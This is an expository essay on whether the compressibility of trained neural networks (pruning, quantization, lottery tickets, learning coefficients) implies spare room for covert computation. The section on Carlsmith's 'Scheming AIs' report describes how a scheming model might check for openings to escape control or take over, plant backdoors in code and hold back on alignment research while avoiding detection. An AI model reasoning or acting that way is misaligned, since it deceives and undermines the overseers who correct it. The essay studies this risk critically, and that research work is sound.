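# Compressibility of trained neural networks and the capacity left for new computation

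## The argument from compressibility to spare room

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them, and some have more than a trillion. After training, engineers can often delete a substantial share of these numbers, or store them less precisely, and the network performs almost as well as before. Post-hoc compressibility is how far a given method can shrink a trained network before its loss (a measure of its average error) on a given data distribution rises by more than a given tolerance.

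Engineers compress networks to save memory, money and electricity. Some people who worry about AI safety also infer from the results that a network could have room for covert computation, meaning computation inside the network that the training objective does not reward and the output does not reveal. They reason that if a network works nearly as well with half its weights gone, then that half was idle and something else could have been running there. The worst case would be a model that reasons about how to gain power while doing its assigned work as well as any other model.

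### How networks learn and how they shrink

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple rule to each result, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a tongue-in-cheek forum post, calls this "a curve-fitting technique", which is about right for present purposes. Training picks the weights so that the function the network computes fits a set of examples.

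The loss is a single number for how badly the function fits. For a language model it is usually an average, over a great deal of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word or word-piece that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. With θ for the full list of weights, L(θ) for the loss and η for a small step size, the rule is

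θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A weight that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of zero, so the rule doesn't change it. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights, and gives no information about a better arrangement far away.

Many training runs add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient maintains it. In its simplest form, with λ for the strength of the decay, the update becomes

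θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

Under this rule, a weight with zero gradient shrinks toward zero, losing the same small fraction of its size at every step.

There are four main ways to compress a trained network. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole units or layers, often with a little retraining afterward. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits per number. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts their memory to a quarter, but every weight remains in rounded form. Low-rank factorization replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of two smaller ones. If the product of a 1,000-by-50 matrix and a 50-by-1,000 matrix is close enough to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, 100,000 numbers can replace a million. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to copy the outputs of the large one and leaves the large network unchanged.

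*Train first VS prune first in neural networks*, another forum post, demonstrates pruning on a network small enough to visualize. The author trained the network to classify points arranged in spirals on a plane, ran the training data through it, and recorded how much each neuron's activation varied. A neuron whose output never changes can be replaced by a constant, so the author removed the neurons that varied least and adjusted the biases to make up for their average output. The map of the network's answers looked the same afterward. Removing half the neurons in both intermediate layers at random, with the same adjustment, often left a large part of the plane misclassified.

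A reply under the post explains why neurons whose activations vary little are usually safe to delete. If a neuron's activation has standard deviation X, removing it should raise the loss by at most KX, where K is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, roughly the most that the layers can amplify a change. This bound is tight enough to be useful when the weights are fairly small, but the reply adds that even a tiny variation could matter when they are large.

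### Why the price of extra reasoning matters

In *Scheming AIs*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AIs that perform well in training might be scheming, meaning that they perform well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 25% if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. One reason Carlsmith gives for comfort is that scheming requires reasoning that other models do not need.

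Carlsmith divides this extra reasoning into three kinds:

- **Deciding to scheme.** The model starts from something it wants that lies beyond the current training episode, and has to work back from there to the conclusion that it should score well now.
- **Checking for an opening.** It has to judge, often enough and accurately enough, whether the time has come to escape human control or take over, while its overseers may be setting traps.
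- **Early undermining.** If it also works against its overseers in the meantime, say by putting backdoors into the code it writes or by holding back on alignment research, it has to plan these actions and plan how not to get caught. This part is optional, since a schemer can simply behave well and wait.

Carlsmith thinks some of these are harder than others. Noticing that scheming would benefit the model is plausibly easy. Checking for an opening looks harder, at least for models only somewhat better than humans, and Carlsmith compares it to deciding whether now is really a good time to steal in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into stealing. Early undermining is harder still, because a spy in the Manhattan Project could pass as loyal by doing the job, while a saboteur had to do something different and hide it.

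Writers on this subject say such reasoning has a "speed cost" because it uses processing that could have gone to the task. Carlsmith warns that the label is loose, because the reasoning may also need its own machinery in the weights and would then take up space as well as time. Compression results bear most directly on the space it would need.

On balance, Carlsmith guesses that these disadvantages outweigh the advantage of scheming, which is that many different goals would motivate it, so training could settle on a simple one. But his guess depends on the extra reasoning hurting performance. If a network has unused capacity, a schemer could do the extra reasoning there and score exactly as well as a model that doesn't do it, and the speed argument would not count against scheming.

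A more tentative argument in the same report would also weaken. Someone who loves stacking bricks will probably stack them better than someone equally clever who does it for a payment in a million years. Similarly, a model that devotes its whole "budget of mental machinery" to the task may outperform one that is after something else. But the limit on that budget matters only if the model has little capacity left over. Carlsmith also suggests that developers could deliberately make scheming a greater handicap by putting models under time pressure or limiting their access to compute. This too works to the extent that scheming and the task compete for something scarce.

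### Who draws the inference

The inference appears in pieces across forum discussions. One discussion on LessWrong followed an experiment in which two researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to solve two small algorithmic problems at once without writing out any steps, and found no sign that it could think about both in parallel. They were interested because a model that does a great deal of unseen thinking is harder to supervise. A commenter found the failure odd and suspected a problem with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, writing that language models have "enormous computational waste and slack, and capacity to spare for multiple problems".

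The commenter was thinking of earlier research in which models learned to handle several problems together. The models were trained on those problems, so the remark is about room for more tasks that training rewards. Concluding that there is also room for unrewarded tasks requires a further step.

A second exchange, about hidden goals, took place in the comments on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*. The post's author writes that every part of a language model "has been relentlessly optimized to contribute to" predicting text, and therefore thinks the model is unlikely to contain a separate process steering its output toward some other end. The author is less confident about AIs that learn by interacting with the real world. One commenter picked up the phrase "a large neural net has a lot of spare neurons" and asked whether we should then expect part of the network to be left blank. Another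 replied that we should, if the lottery ticket hypothesis is true.

According to this hypothesis, a large untrained network already contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach comparable accuracy if trained alone. The second participant took it to mean that some parts of a network start out close to useful and improve, while others start out so far from useful that training merely stops them from interfering. Distillation seemed to fit, because training a large network and condensing it gives a better small network than training the small one directly.

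*Train first VS prune first in neural networks* reaches a similar conclusion from its experiments with spirals. After the pruning did no harm, the author writes that "some neurons in a neural net aren't doing anything" and that no small change would make them helpful.

The clearest example of leftover room comes from *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, a collection of one contributor's forum comments. Hobson imagines a network that has a megabyte of memory and can represent any program of that length. If it stores its training data in a lookup table that needs half a megabyte, the other half is "free to be any rubbish". Hobson uses the example to count networks. Half a megabyte is about four million bits, so around 2 to the power of four million different settings would contain the same table and differ only in the rubbish. People who worry about covert computation imagine a working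 program in place of the rubbish.

### The argument step by step

Nobody in these exchanges lays the whole argument out. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A trained network compresses with little loss of performance.
2. So the part that compression removed did nothing that training rewards.
3. So that part could hold another computation at no loss.
4. So gradient descent would let such a computation form there and stay.

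Conclusion: covert computation is free.

Premise 1 is an observation, and its strength depends on the compression method, the data, and how much loss counts as little, none of which it specifies. In the spiral experiment, the method was to remove the least variable neurons, the data were the training points, and the test was whether two pictures looked alike. For a language model, the details might be 4-bit rounding, a sample of web text, and a one percent rise in average loss. The argument also works only if the measured loss tracks whatever training rewarded, since premise 2 is about reward.

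The step to premise 2 infers what a part was for from the effect of removing it. Engineers call structure redundant if they can remove it with little change in average loss, but such structure may still serve a purpose. To conclude that a part "did nothing that training rewards", one has to rule out several functions that might not show up in the average. The part might handle inputs so rare that they hardly affect the average loss. It may have helped the network learn earlier in training, or it may back up other parts whose failure would otherwise raise the loss.

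Premise 3 is that, if θ is the network's current setting of the weights, there is another setting, θ*, with a loss no higher than L(θ), at which the network does everything it did before and also carries out a second computation. This can be true only if the removed pieces can together support a computation. Ten thousand weights scattered singly across a hundred layers may be less useful than ten thousand in one connected block. The second computation also has to get its inputs from somewhere in the network, finish within the layers available to it, and keep its intermediate results from interfering with the first.

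An argument from quantization to spare room needs an extra step. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 without harm shows that the fine detail of their values was unimportant. But it frees no neurons, so one would need to explain how a second computation could use the trailing digits of weights that the first computation is still using.

In the argument's conclusion, "free" means only that the loss does not rise. Carlsmith points out that gradient descent may also tend to find faster networks, regardless of any effect on reward, which would count against models that do extra reasoning. Training might therefore seldom produce a covert computation, even one that does not lower reward.

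### Room, origin and persistence

Premise 4 is the one about training, and it combines two claims, that a covert computation would form and that it would stay. Neither claim follows from the network having spare room.

Hobson's half megabyte could hold a chess program, a plan for escaping from a data center, or any of an enormous number of strings that do nothing. To claim that one of the organized strings would appear, the argument needs a process that writes it. Gradient descent is the only candidate in ordinary training, and where the loss does not depend on a weight, the gradient is zero. A direction in parameter space along which the training loss does not change, or hardly changes, is called a flat direction. The loss neither stops the weights from drifting along it nor pushes them along it. The argument therefore needs something else to push them, perhaps the noise of random batches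 or a computation that first arose because it was useful for something.

Whether a covert computation would persist is a separate question from whether it would arise. If one did arise, training would continue for many more steps, each of which might change weights that the computation shares with the rest of the network. Weight decay might also shrink whatever the gradient does not maintain. One participant in the "spare neurons" exchange ended up believing that a hidden process would survive further training but doubting that it would ever arise.

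Usable slack is narrower than room, though it does not go as far as premise 4. It is capacity that gradient descent could use for a new computation without raising the loss on what the network already does. A researcher could look for it by rewarding a trained network for a second task and checking whether it learns that task without getting worse at the first. Success would show that the capacity exists and that gradient descent can use it. But the second task would be rewarded throughout, so the experiment would not show whether an unrewarded computation forms or lasts. Writing a second computation into the weights by hand would show only that the room exists.

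### Spare capacity and weak selection

The word "slack" has two meanings here. The commenter who wrote of "waste and slack" meant unused capacity inside the model. Carlsmith uses it to describe how strongly training optimizes. A high-slack training process does not optimize strongly enough to remove small inefficiencies, such as a slightly wasteful computation. "Weak selection" is a clearer name for high slack in this second sense.

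Carlsmith's very rough estimate is that scheming might take up something like a tenth of a percent of a model's compute. At that size, the extra compute would count against schemers only if training is sensitive to such small differences, and Carlsmith is not sure that it would be. Other factors could easily outweigh them, such as how large a scratchpad the model gets for its reasoning or how early the developers stop training.

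Either spare room or loose training could let a covert computation survive, and a network can have one without the other. In a network with no spare room, a covert computation displaces a little useful work and keeps the loss slightly higher than it could be. It survives if training is too loose to remove it, but longer or stricter training might do so. In a network with spare room, the computation can sit in an idle part and displace nothing, so removing it would not lower the loss, however strict the training. Further training would not affect the idle part unless weight decay or some other pressure acted there.

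A pruning result is evidence about how much of a network one can do without, but it provides very little evidence about how strongly training acts to remove unhelpful computation. To measure that, a researcher would have to insert a computation that raises the training loss by a small, known amount and see how long further training takes to remove it.

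## What a compression result measures

Engineers usually report compression as a percentage, such as "90% of the weights removed". The same network can give very different percentages if the method, the tolerance or the data changes.

El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, write the question out in full. They take a network Φ, a data distribution D, a share p of the weights and an error threshold ε. They then ask whether some version Φ̂ of the network, with at most a share p of its weights different from zero, satisfies

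L(Φ̂; D) ≤ L(Φ; D) + ε

where L(Φ; D) is the network's average loss on D. Post-hoc compressibility under pruning is the smallest p at which a stated method finds such a Φ̂. For quantization, the number of distinct values that the weights may take replaces p. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Neural Network Compression from Sparse Linear Approximation*, define the two figures that papers usually quote. If m weights out of M survive, the compression ratio is M/m and the pruning ratio is 1 − m/M. Cutting 1,000 weights to 100 gives a compression ratio of 10 and a pruning ratio of 90%.

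No compression method tries every possible smaller network, so a published compression ratio shows that the network can be compressed at least that much. A better method may compress it further.

The tolerance matters just as much. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compressed language models until the loss had risen by 0.5. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as it usually does, this means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word-piece falls by about 39%. They chose 0.5 because their curves bend sharply near there, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. That is reasonable for comparing models, but when performance drops this much, we learn little about whether the lost detail was unused.

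How much harm compression appears to do depends on the measure of error. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla reported in *Optimal Brain Damage* that, to their surprise, they could remove the second-to-last layer of a network trained to classify handwritten digits, halving its roughly 10,000 parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training data but only 50% on new test data, and the share of test digits misclassified fell.

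The choice of test data can also change the result. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a large part of a language model's capacity goes to memorized text, much of which may be irrelevant to a particular ability. The same model might therefore compress much further when tested only on that ability than when tested on a broad sample of web text.

### The cost of removing a weight

The simplest way to prune is to delete the smallest weights first. Le Cun and colleagues argue that what matters is how much the loss rises when a weight goes, which they call its saliency. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the loss each time would take too long, so they estimate the rise from the shape of the loss around the trained setting. If each weight i changes by a small amount δ_i, the loss changes by approximately

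δL ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_(i≠j) h_ij δ_i δ_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss as weight i moves, and h_ii is the curvature, or how sharply that slope changes. The cross terms h_ij describe how the effect of moving weight i depends on moving weight j. Together, the h values form the curvature matrix, or Hessian.

Three approximations make this usable. Training has finished, so the slopes are zero. The cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, so the cross terms drop out. And the loss is close enough to quadratic that higher-order terms don't matter. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so what remains is

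cost ≈ ½ h w²

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 200 raises the loss by about 1, while deleting a weight ten times larger, 1, with curvature 0.5 raises it by only about 0.25.

Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights from a later digit reader with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting them in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it so much that the curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted loss matched the real loss for about the first 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the weights. After that, the terms left out of the prediction were too large to ignore. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in performance. The same deletions without retraining left a higher loss, so the network's compressibility depends on whether the method includes retraining.

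Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, soon afterward introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the cross terms. It looks for the change to all the weights that sets one of them, w_q, to zero and raises the loss as little as possible. With H for the curvature matrix, H⁻¹ for its inverse, and e_q for a list with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere, the answer is

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹ e_q

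cost = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

The first formula gives the adjustment to every weight, including those that are not removed. The second gives the increase in error after the adjustment, and it reduces to ½ h w² when there are no cross terms. The cross terms were large in every problem Hassibi and Stork examined.

Their smallest test was a nine-weight network trained on exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Pruning by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. After either of the first two deletions, no amount of further training let the network solve the problem. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusted the remaining eight weights, and the resulting network had zero error, which showed, as the other two methods had not, that eight weights were enough.

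On the MONK's problems, three standard classification puzzles, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Other researchers had trained these networks with weight decay, which had left many weights that a good method could remove. The networks are tiny by current standards, and the percentages removed may not carry over to large ones. The algebra for adjusting the remaining weights after a deletion does carry over, and it matters for premise 2 of the argument from compressibility because the adjusted weights may be taking over the deleted weight's work.

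### Three networks with a weight to spare

The smallest example has two weights. Let

f(x) = (a + b)x

and suppose that training rewards the network for outputting x itself. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is (a + b − 1)². Training could stop at a = b = 0.5, where the loss is zero.

Setting b to zero and leaving a alone gives f(x) = 0.5x and raises the loss to 0.25. Optimal Brain Damage predicts exactly this, since the curvature for b is 2 and ½ × 2 × 0.5² is 0.25. But setting b to zero and raising a to 1 does not change the loss. Every entry of the curvature matrix is 2, so its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 4 and 0. The curvature is 4 in the direction in which a and b rise together, and 0 in the flat direction in which one rises as the other falls by the same amount.

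The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula uses the inverse of the curvature matrix, which doesn't exist when the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Hassibi and Stork therefore add a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ to each diagonal entry. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the formula changes *a* from 0.5 to 0.999975. They note that the curvature matrix normally has a zero eigenvalue before much pruning has taken place.

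Half the weights in this network are redundant, but it has no room for a new computation. Moving along the flat direction does not change the network's output on any input, including inputs that were not in the training data. One could store a message in the exact value of b and adjust a to compensate, but the message would never affect what the network does. A duplicated neuron with its own adjustable inputs is less clear-cut, because merging the copies could free one of them to respond to something else.

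Now suppose that the network has two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂

and that x₂ is always zero in training. If the target is x₁, the loss is (a − 1)² and does not depend on b. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so there is again one flat direction, and again one can delete b at no cost. But here b can hold something new. If x₂ is 5 after deployment and b is 3, the output changes by 15. On the training data b·x₂ is always zero, so the weight stores a response to an input that has not yet come. This is real room, though so far only for behavior that stays inactive throughout training.

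A third network has the same formula, but x₂ varies in training independently of x₁ and also has a mean square of 1. The target is still x₁, so the network has to learn to ignore x₂. The loss is (a − 1)² + b², and training ends at a = 1 and b = 0. Deleting b doesn't change the loss because b is already zero, but changing b to 1 would raise the loss by 1.

| Network | Cost of deleting b alone | Cost if a may change too | Eigenvalues | Can b take a new value at no cost? |
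|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job: (a + b)x, a = b = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 4, 0 | Only if a cancels the change |
| Silent input: a·x₁ + b·x₂, x₂ always zero | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | Yes |
| Learned zero: a·x₁ + b·x₂, x₂ varies, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | No |

A pruning method that retunes the remaining weights can remove half the weights from all three networks without hurting performance. In the learned-zero network, the saliency ½hw² of a zero weight is zero because w is zero, even though h, the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight, is not. A low saliency can therefore mean either that changing the weight barely affects the loss or that the weight is already near the only value that works.

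Large networks can spread a computation across thousands of weights in the same way. El Cheairi and colleagues prove that a network has an accurate pruned version, whatever data it was trained on, if its layer sizes and the scale of its weights meet certain conditions. For example, a layer can have many more inputs than outputs and no very large weights.

The proof replaces a weight w with w/p with probability p, and with zero otherwise. If p is 0.1, a surviving weight becomes ten times larger. The average replacement equals the original weight, and in a wide enough layer the many small errors nearly cancel. The error bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, so for a deep network the guarantee may require layers much wider than anyone uses. In the paper's simulations, though, the error from a fixed amount of pruning fell as the networks got wider.

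The remaining weights in a pruned layer can stand in for the removed ones even if every removed weight was contributing to the output. Successful pruning therefore doesn't show that the removed weights were unused, just as predicting an election from a thousand interviews doesn't show that nobody else voted.

Yang and colleagues describe a kind of compressibility that fits premise 2 better. They bound the error that pruning adds by a quantity that is small when a few large weights dominate each neuron. If a neuron keeps m of its inputs, its part of the bound is proportional to

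(Σ |w_i|^q)^(1/q) × m^(1/2 − 1/q)

for some q between 0 and 1. With q = ½, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1 for the first factor. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same sum of squares and give 8. In a network where a few weights dominate, most of what pruning removes really was small. Even there a small weight may be a learned zero, and the pruning ratio would not reveal it.

### Counting the good settings

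Because a pruning ratio depends so much on the method, it would help to have a measure of the network itself. Urdshals and colleagues base one on volume. They ask how large a region of parameter space around the trained setting has a loss within ε of the minimum there. A theorem from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter settings can give the same function, says that as ε shrinks this volume behaves like

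V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in simple cases, and c is a constant. In a model with d parameters and curvature in every direction, λ is d/2. The learned-zero network has two parameters and curvature in both directions, so λ is 1, and a tolerance 100 times tighter makes the good region 100 times smaller. In the shared-job network only the sum a + b matters, so λ is ½, and the same change in tolerance makes the region only 10 times smaller.

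The link to compression comes from the problem of sending n examples to a receiver who already knows the network's architecture. The sender first describes a setting of the weights, then sends the examples in a code based on the resulting network's predictions. If the good region is large, a rough description of the weights is enough, and it takes few bits. But a rougher description makes the predictions slightly worse, which lengthens the second part of the message. The total message is shortest when the tolerance is about 1/n.

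The redundancy R_n is the number of extra bits this takes compared with a sender who knows the true distribution of the data. This is a different use of the word from structure that one can remove. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for a suitable code,

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20. The leading term is then 20 bits for the learned-zero network and 10 for the shared-job network, so the flat direction saves 10 bits.

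Ordinary rounding may not achieve the saving. Urdshals and colleagues connect the theory to quantization with a less formal argument that compares the volume of one cell of the rounding grid with the volume of the good region. It gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But a cell with the same volume as the good region may not fit inside it. In the shared-job network, with both weights between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the good region is a diagonal strip about 0.014 wide with an area of about 0.02. A square cell of that area is about 0.14 wide, ten times the width of the strip. Rounding a and b separately on such a grid could raise the loss far beyond the tolerance. A method that chose the two values together could do much better.

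Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. The models had from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the copies came from between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They also estimated λ by moving the weights at random near their trained values, with a bias toward low loss, and measuring how much the average loss rose.

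Copies with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Other compression methods matched λ less closely. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as λ rose, but it leveled off late in training for the largest model. When attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) were removed at random and the model was briefly retrained, the curves were too jagged to compare with λ.

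This is good evidence that λ and the number of levels move together during training, but there are reasons for caution. Both rise with the number of training steps, and plotting the levels against steps gives similar curves. The straight-line fits leave out some of the checkpoints. Both measurements also come from disturbing the weights and watching the loss, so some agreement is unsurprising. Urdshals and colleagues treat the comparison partly as a check on their estimates of λ, whose size they consider unrealistic. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. With λ at 300 and a tolerance of one in a million, the leading term would be about 6,000 bits, so less than a kilobyte would specify a language model. Exact values of λ are hard to find even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes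 that an earlier bound for three-layer networks is sometimes far from the known value.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show whether a network could take on new computation. λ is 1 for the learned-zero network, which sets it apart, but ½ for both the shared-job network, which has no room for anything new, and the silent-input network, which does. The volume of good settings measures how many ways there are to do the present task equally well. It doesn't measure whether those settings behave differently on other inputs, or whether gradient descent could use the difference. Finding that out requires a direct test for usable slack, with a second rewarded task.

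### The information in the pruning mask

Suppose a network has 100 inputs and the right answer depends on only five of them. After pruning, the network may have just five weights left, but a full description of it must also specify which five inputs they connect to. There are about 75 million ways to choose five inputs from 100, so specifying them takes about 26 bits of information, which the network learned from the training data.

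Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, use this idea to explain why pruning a network before training usually works worse than pruning it afterward, even when the same number of weights survive. They describe a pruned network by its weights and its mask, a list with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each that goes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their effective parameter count is

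p_eff = I(m; D) + E[‖m‖₁]

In this formula, m is the mask and D is the training data. The first term is the mutual information between them, which measures how much we could learn about one from the other. It is zero if the mask does not depend on the data. The second term is the expected number of surviving weights. The exact version multiplies this term by a logarithmic factor to account for their precision.

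The mask's share of the information can be large. If 50,000 out of a million weights survive, the mask can carry up to about 286,000 bits, or nearly six per surviving weight. Kumar and colleagues use this upper limit as an illustration and do not show that real masks come close to it.

The paper's main theorem applies to networks that fit noisy data so closely that they must have learned some of the noise. For n examples of dimension d, the maximum rate at which such a network's output changes with its input is at least roughly proportional to √(nd / p_eff), where p_eff is the effective parameter count. A network with a low p_eff can therefore fit the noise only if its output changes sharply in places. If a network with very few weights fits the noise smoothly, its mask must contribute the rest of p_eff.

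Kumar and colleagues mostly used substitutes for mutual information in their experiments, because it is very hard to compute except in tiny networks. One substitute was the share of noisy training examples that a pruned network could memorize. They tested small networks on 30 random points with random labels, averaging over 250 runs, and on noisy versions of two standard image datasets. At the same number of surviving weights, networks pruned with the help of training memorized more than networks pruned before training.

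They also measured the correlation between a network's output and the noise in its training labels. They alternated training with removing the smallest 20% of the weights, and the correlation rose during each round of training and fell after each cut. It kept recovering until only about 10% of the weights remained. When they added enough noise to the gradients, the correlation disappeared, which suggests that the information had come from the data through the gradients. For a network with 21 parameters and six training examples, they could directly estimate the information in the mask, which specifies the weights to keep. Masks made after training contained more information than masks made before training.

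The theorem doesn't cover large language models, which see most of their training text once and so don't fit it below the noise level. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for them but have not shown it. In any network, though, a list of surviving weights is incomplete without their positions, and when training determined those positions, the zeros are part of what the network learned. In the network with 100 inputs, the 95 missing weights are why it ignores 95 irrelevant inputs, and putting other values there would make its answers worse.

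### What premise 2 would need

Premise 2 is that the part compression removed did nothing that training rewards. A pruning ratio of 90% shows only that some network with a tenth of the weights, perhaps after retuning, has nearly the same average loss on the data tested. To support the premise, a researcher would have to delete the weights without adjusting the others, so that the remaining weights could not compensate. The loss would then have to stay almost exactly the same on every kind of input that training rewarded.

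Even that would not rule out learned zeros. A further test would fill the deleted positions with random values of ordinary size and measure the loss again. A random value for b almost always raises the loss in the shared-job and learned-zero networks, but never in the silent-input network. Pruning experiments normally hold deleted weights at zero, so a compression ratio gives no information about the result of this test.

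If a set of weights in a trained network could be overwritten without raising the loss, those weights would be available for new computation. They might still have been necessary during training, and measuring the final loss could not show whether they were.

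## Redundancy that helps training or protects against damage

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, keeps its accuracy when only 16.8% of its weights remain. Frankle and Bau (2019) showed this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* by deleting 20% of the weights at a time and retraining after each cut. They conclude that the vast majority of a network's parameters are superfluous "at the end of training". That qualification matters because a network may need some weights to learn a function but not to compute it afterwards. It may also need some weights to handle conditions that a clean test leaves out, such as noisy inputs.

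### Solutions that a small network does not find

If a small network can do the job, it would be cheaper to train the small one from the start. This usually goes badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, deleted weights at random before training. The fewer weights a network had, the more slowly it learned and the less accurate it ended up. They then found small networks that did learn well, using this procedure:

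1. Give a large network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights in each layer, for example 20% of them.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in the saved copy.
5. Train again with the deleted weights held at zero, then repeat from step 3.

After seven rounds of pruning, about 21% of the weights remain. In a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, the version with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. A version with 3.6% of the weights matched the full network's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin call such subnetworks winning tickets.

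"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" compared a winning ticket, a pruned network reset to its original starting values, with a control that had the same connections but new random starting values. With 21% of the weights remaining, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate, so its advantage did not come from the connections alone.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more small networks, which makes it more likely that one of them starts in a good position. The number of possible small networks grows quickly with size. There are 252 ways to choose five weights out of 10, and 15,504 ways to choose five out of 20. On this view, most of the deleted weights turned out not to be needed, but training had to start with many because nobody knew in advance which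 ones would be useful.

Later work confirms that iterative pruning can find the tickets only after the full network has been trained, but it also suggests that their success depends less on lucky initial weights than the lottery metaphor implies. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found evidence that tickets, when retrained, return to the region of parameter space that the full network had already reached.

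Apart from luck, the starting values may matter because they affect the order of the hidden neurons. Hidden neurons can be reordered without changing the function, so a list of connections that suits one network may not fit another whose neurons are in a different order. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, rearranged the list to match a new network and got significantly better accuracy. The effect of new starting values also varies between architectures. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), two standard image networks did about as well with new starting values, while the performance of a small vision transformer fell much more.

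If engineers could identify the right connections before training, they wouldn't need to train the large network. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four methods that try to do this. The simplest deletes the smallest starting weights. Another, SNIP, deletes the weights with the smallest product of weight and gradient. They compared these methods with deleting the smallest weights after training, and retrained every pruned network on a full schedule.

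| Image classifier | Most weights deleted before training at full accuracy | Most weights deleted after training at full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.3% | 96.5% |
| VGG-16 | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-20 | No more than random deletion allows | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50 | No more than random deletion allows | 67.2% |

The networks in this table were all pruned in one step, which is why the figure for ResNet-50 is lower than the one Frankle and Bau reached by pruning in rounds. When pruning came first, ResNet-18 had to keep 10.7% of its weights instead of 3.5%, about three times as many.

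Frankle and colleagues also shuffled which weights each early-pruning method deleted within a layer, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had found a useful proportion of weights to delete in each layer, but not which individual connections to delete. Shuffling does lower the accuracy of networks pruned after training, which fits Kumar and colleagues' account that the positions of the surviving weights carry information from the training data.

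The early methods did better when the researchers applied them partway through training, but they matched the full network only when applied nearly halfway through, and sometimes not even then. Another technique keeps the network small throughout training but repeatedly changes which connections it has. According to Frankle and colleagues, one such method had to train for five times as long to match pruning after training. A large network may therefore save time by trying many connections at once that a small one would have to try in turn.

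### Progress along nearly flat directions

A network's flat directions can also be useful during training. In a network that sorts inputs into k classes, the curvature matrix typically has about k eigenvalues far larger than the rest. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the few corresponding directions, and suggested that learning may happen mostly there. If so, the many other directions would contribute little and could fairly be called unused.

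Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by removing parts of each update. They trained small networks with SGD until about 95% of the gradient, measured by length, lay in the high-curvature directions, and then continued training three copies. The first used the full updates. The second used only the part of each update in the high-curvature directions, and its loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. The third used only the remaining part, and its loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though most of each update had been removed.

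The networks still had a lot to learn when the researchers made the switch. An image classifier was right on about 53% of its training examples and a small language model on about 69%.

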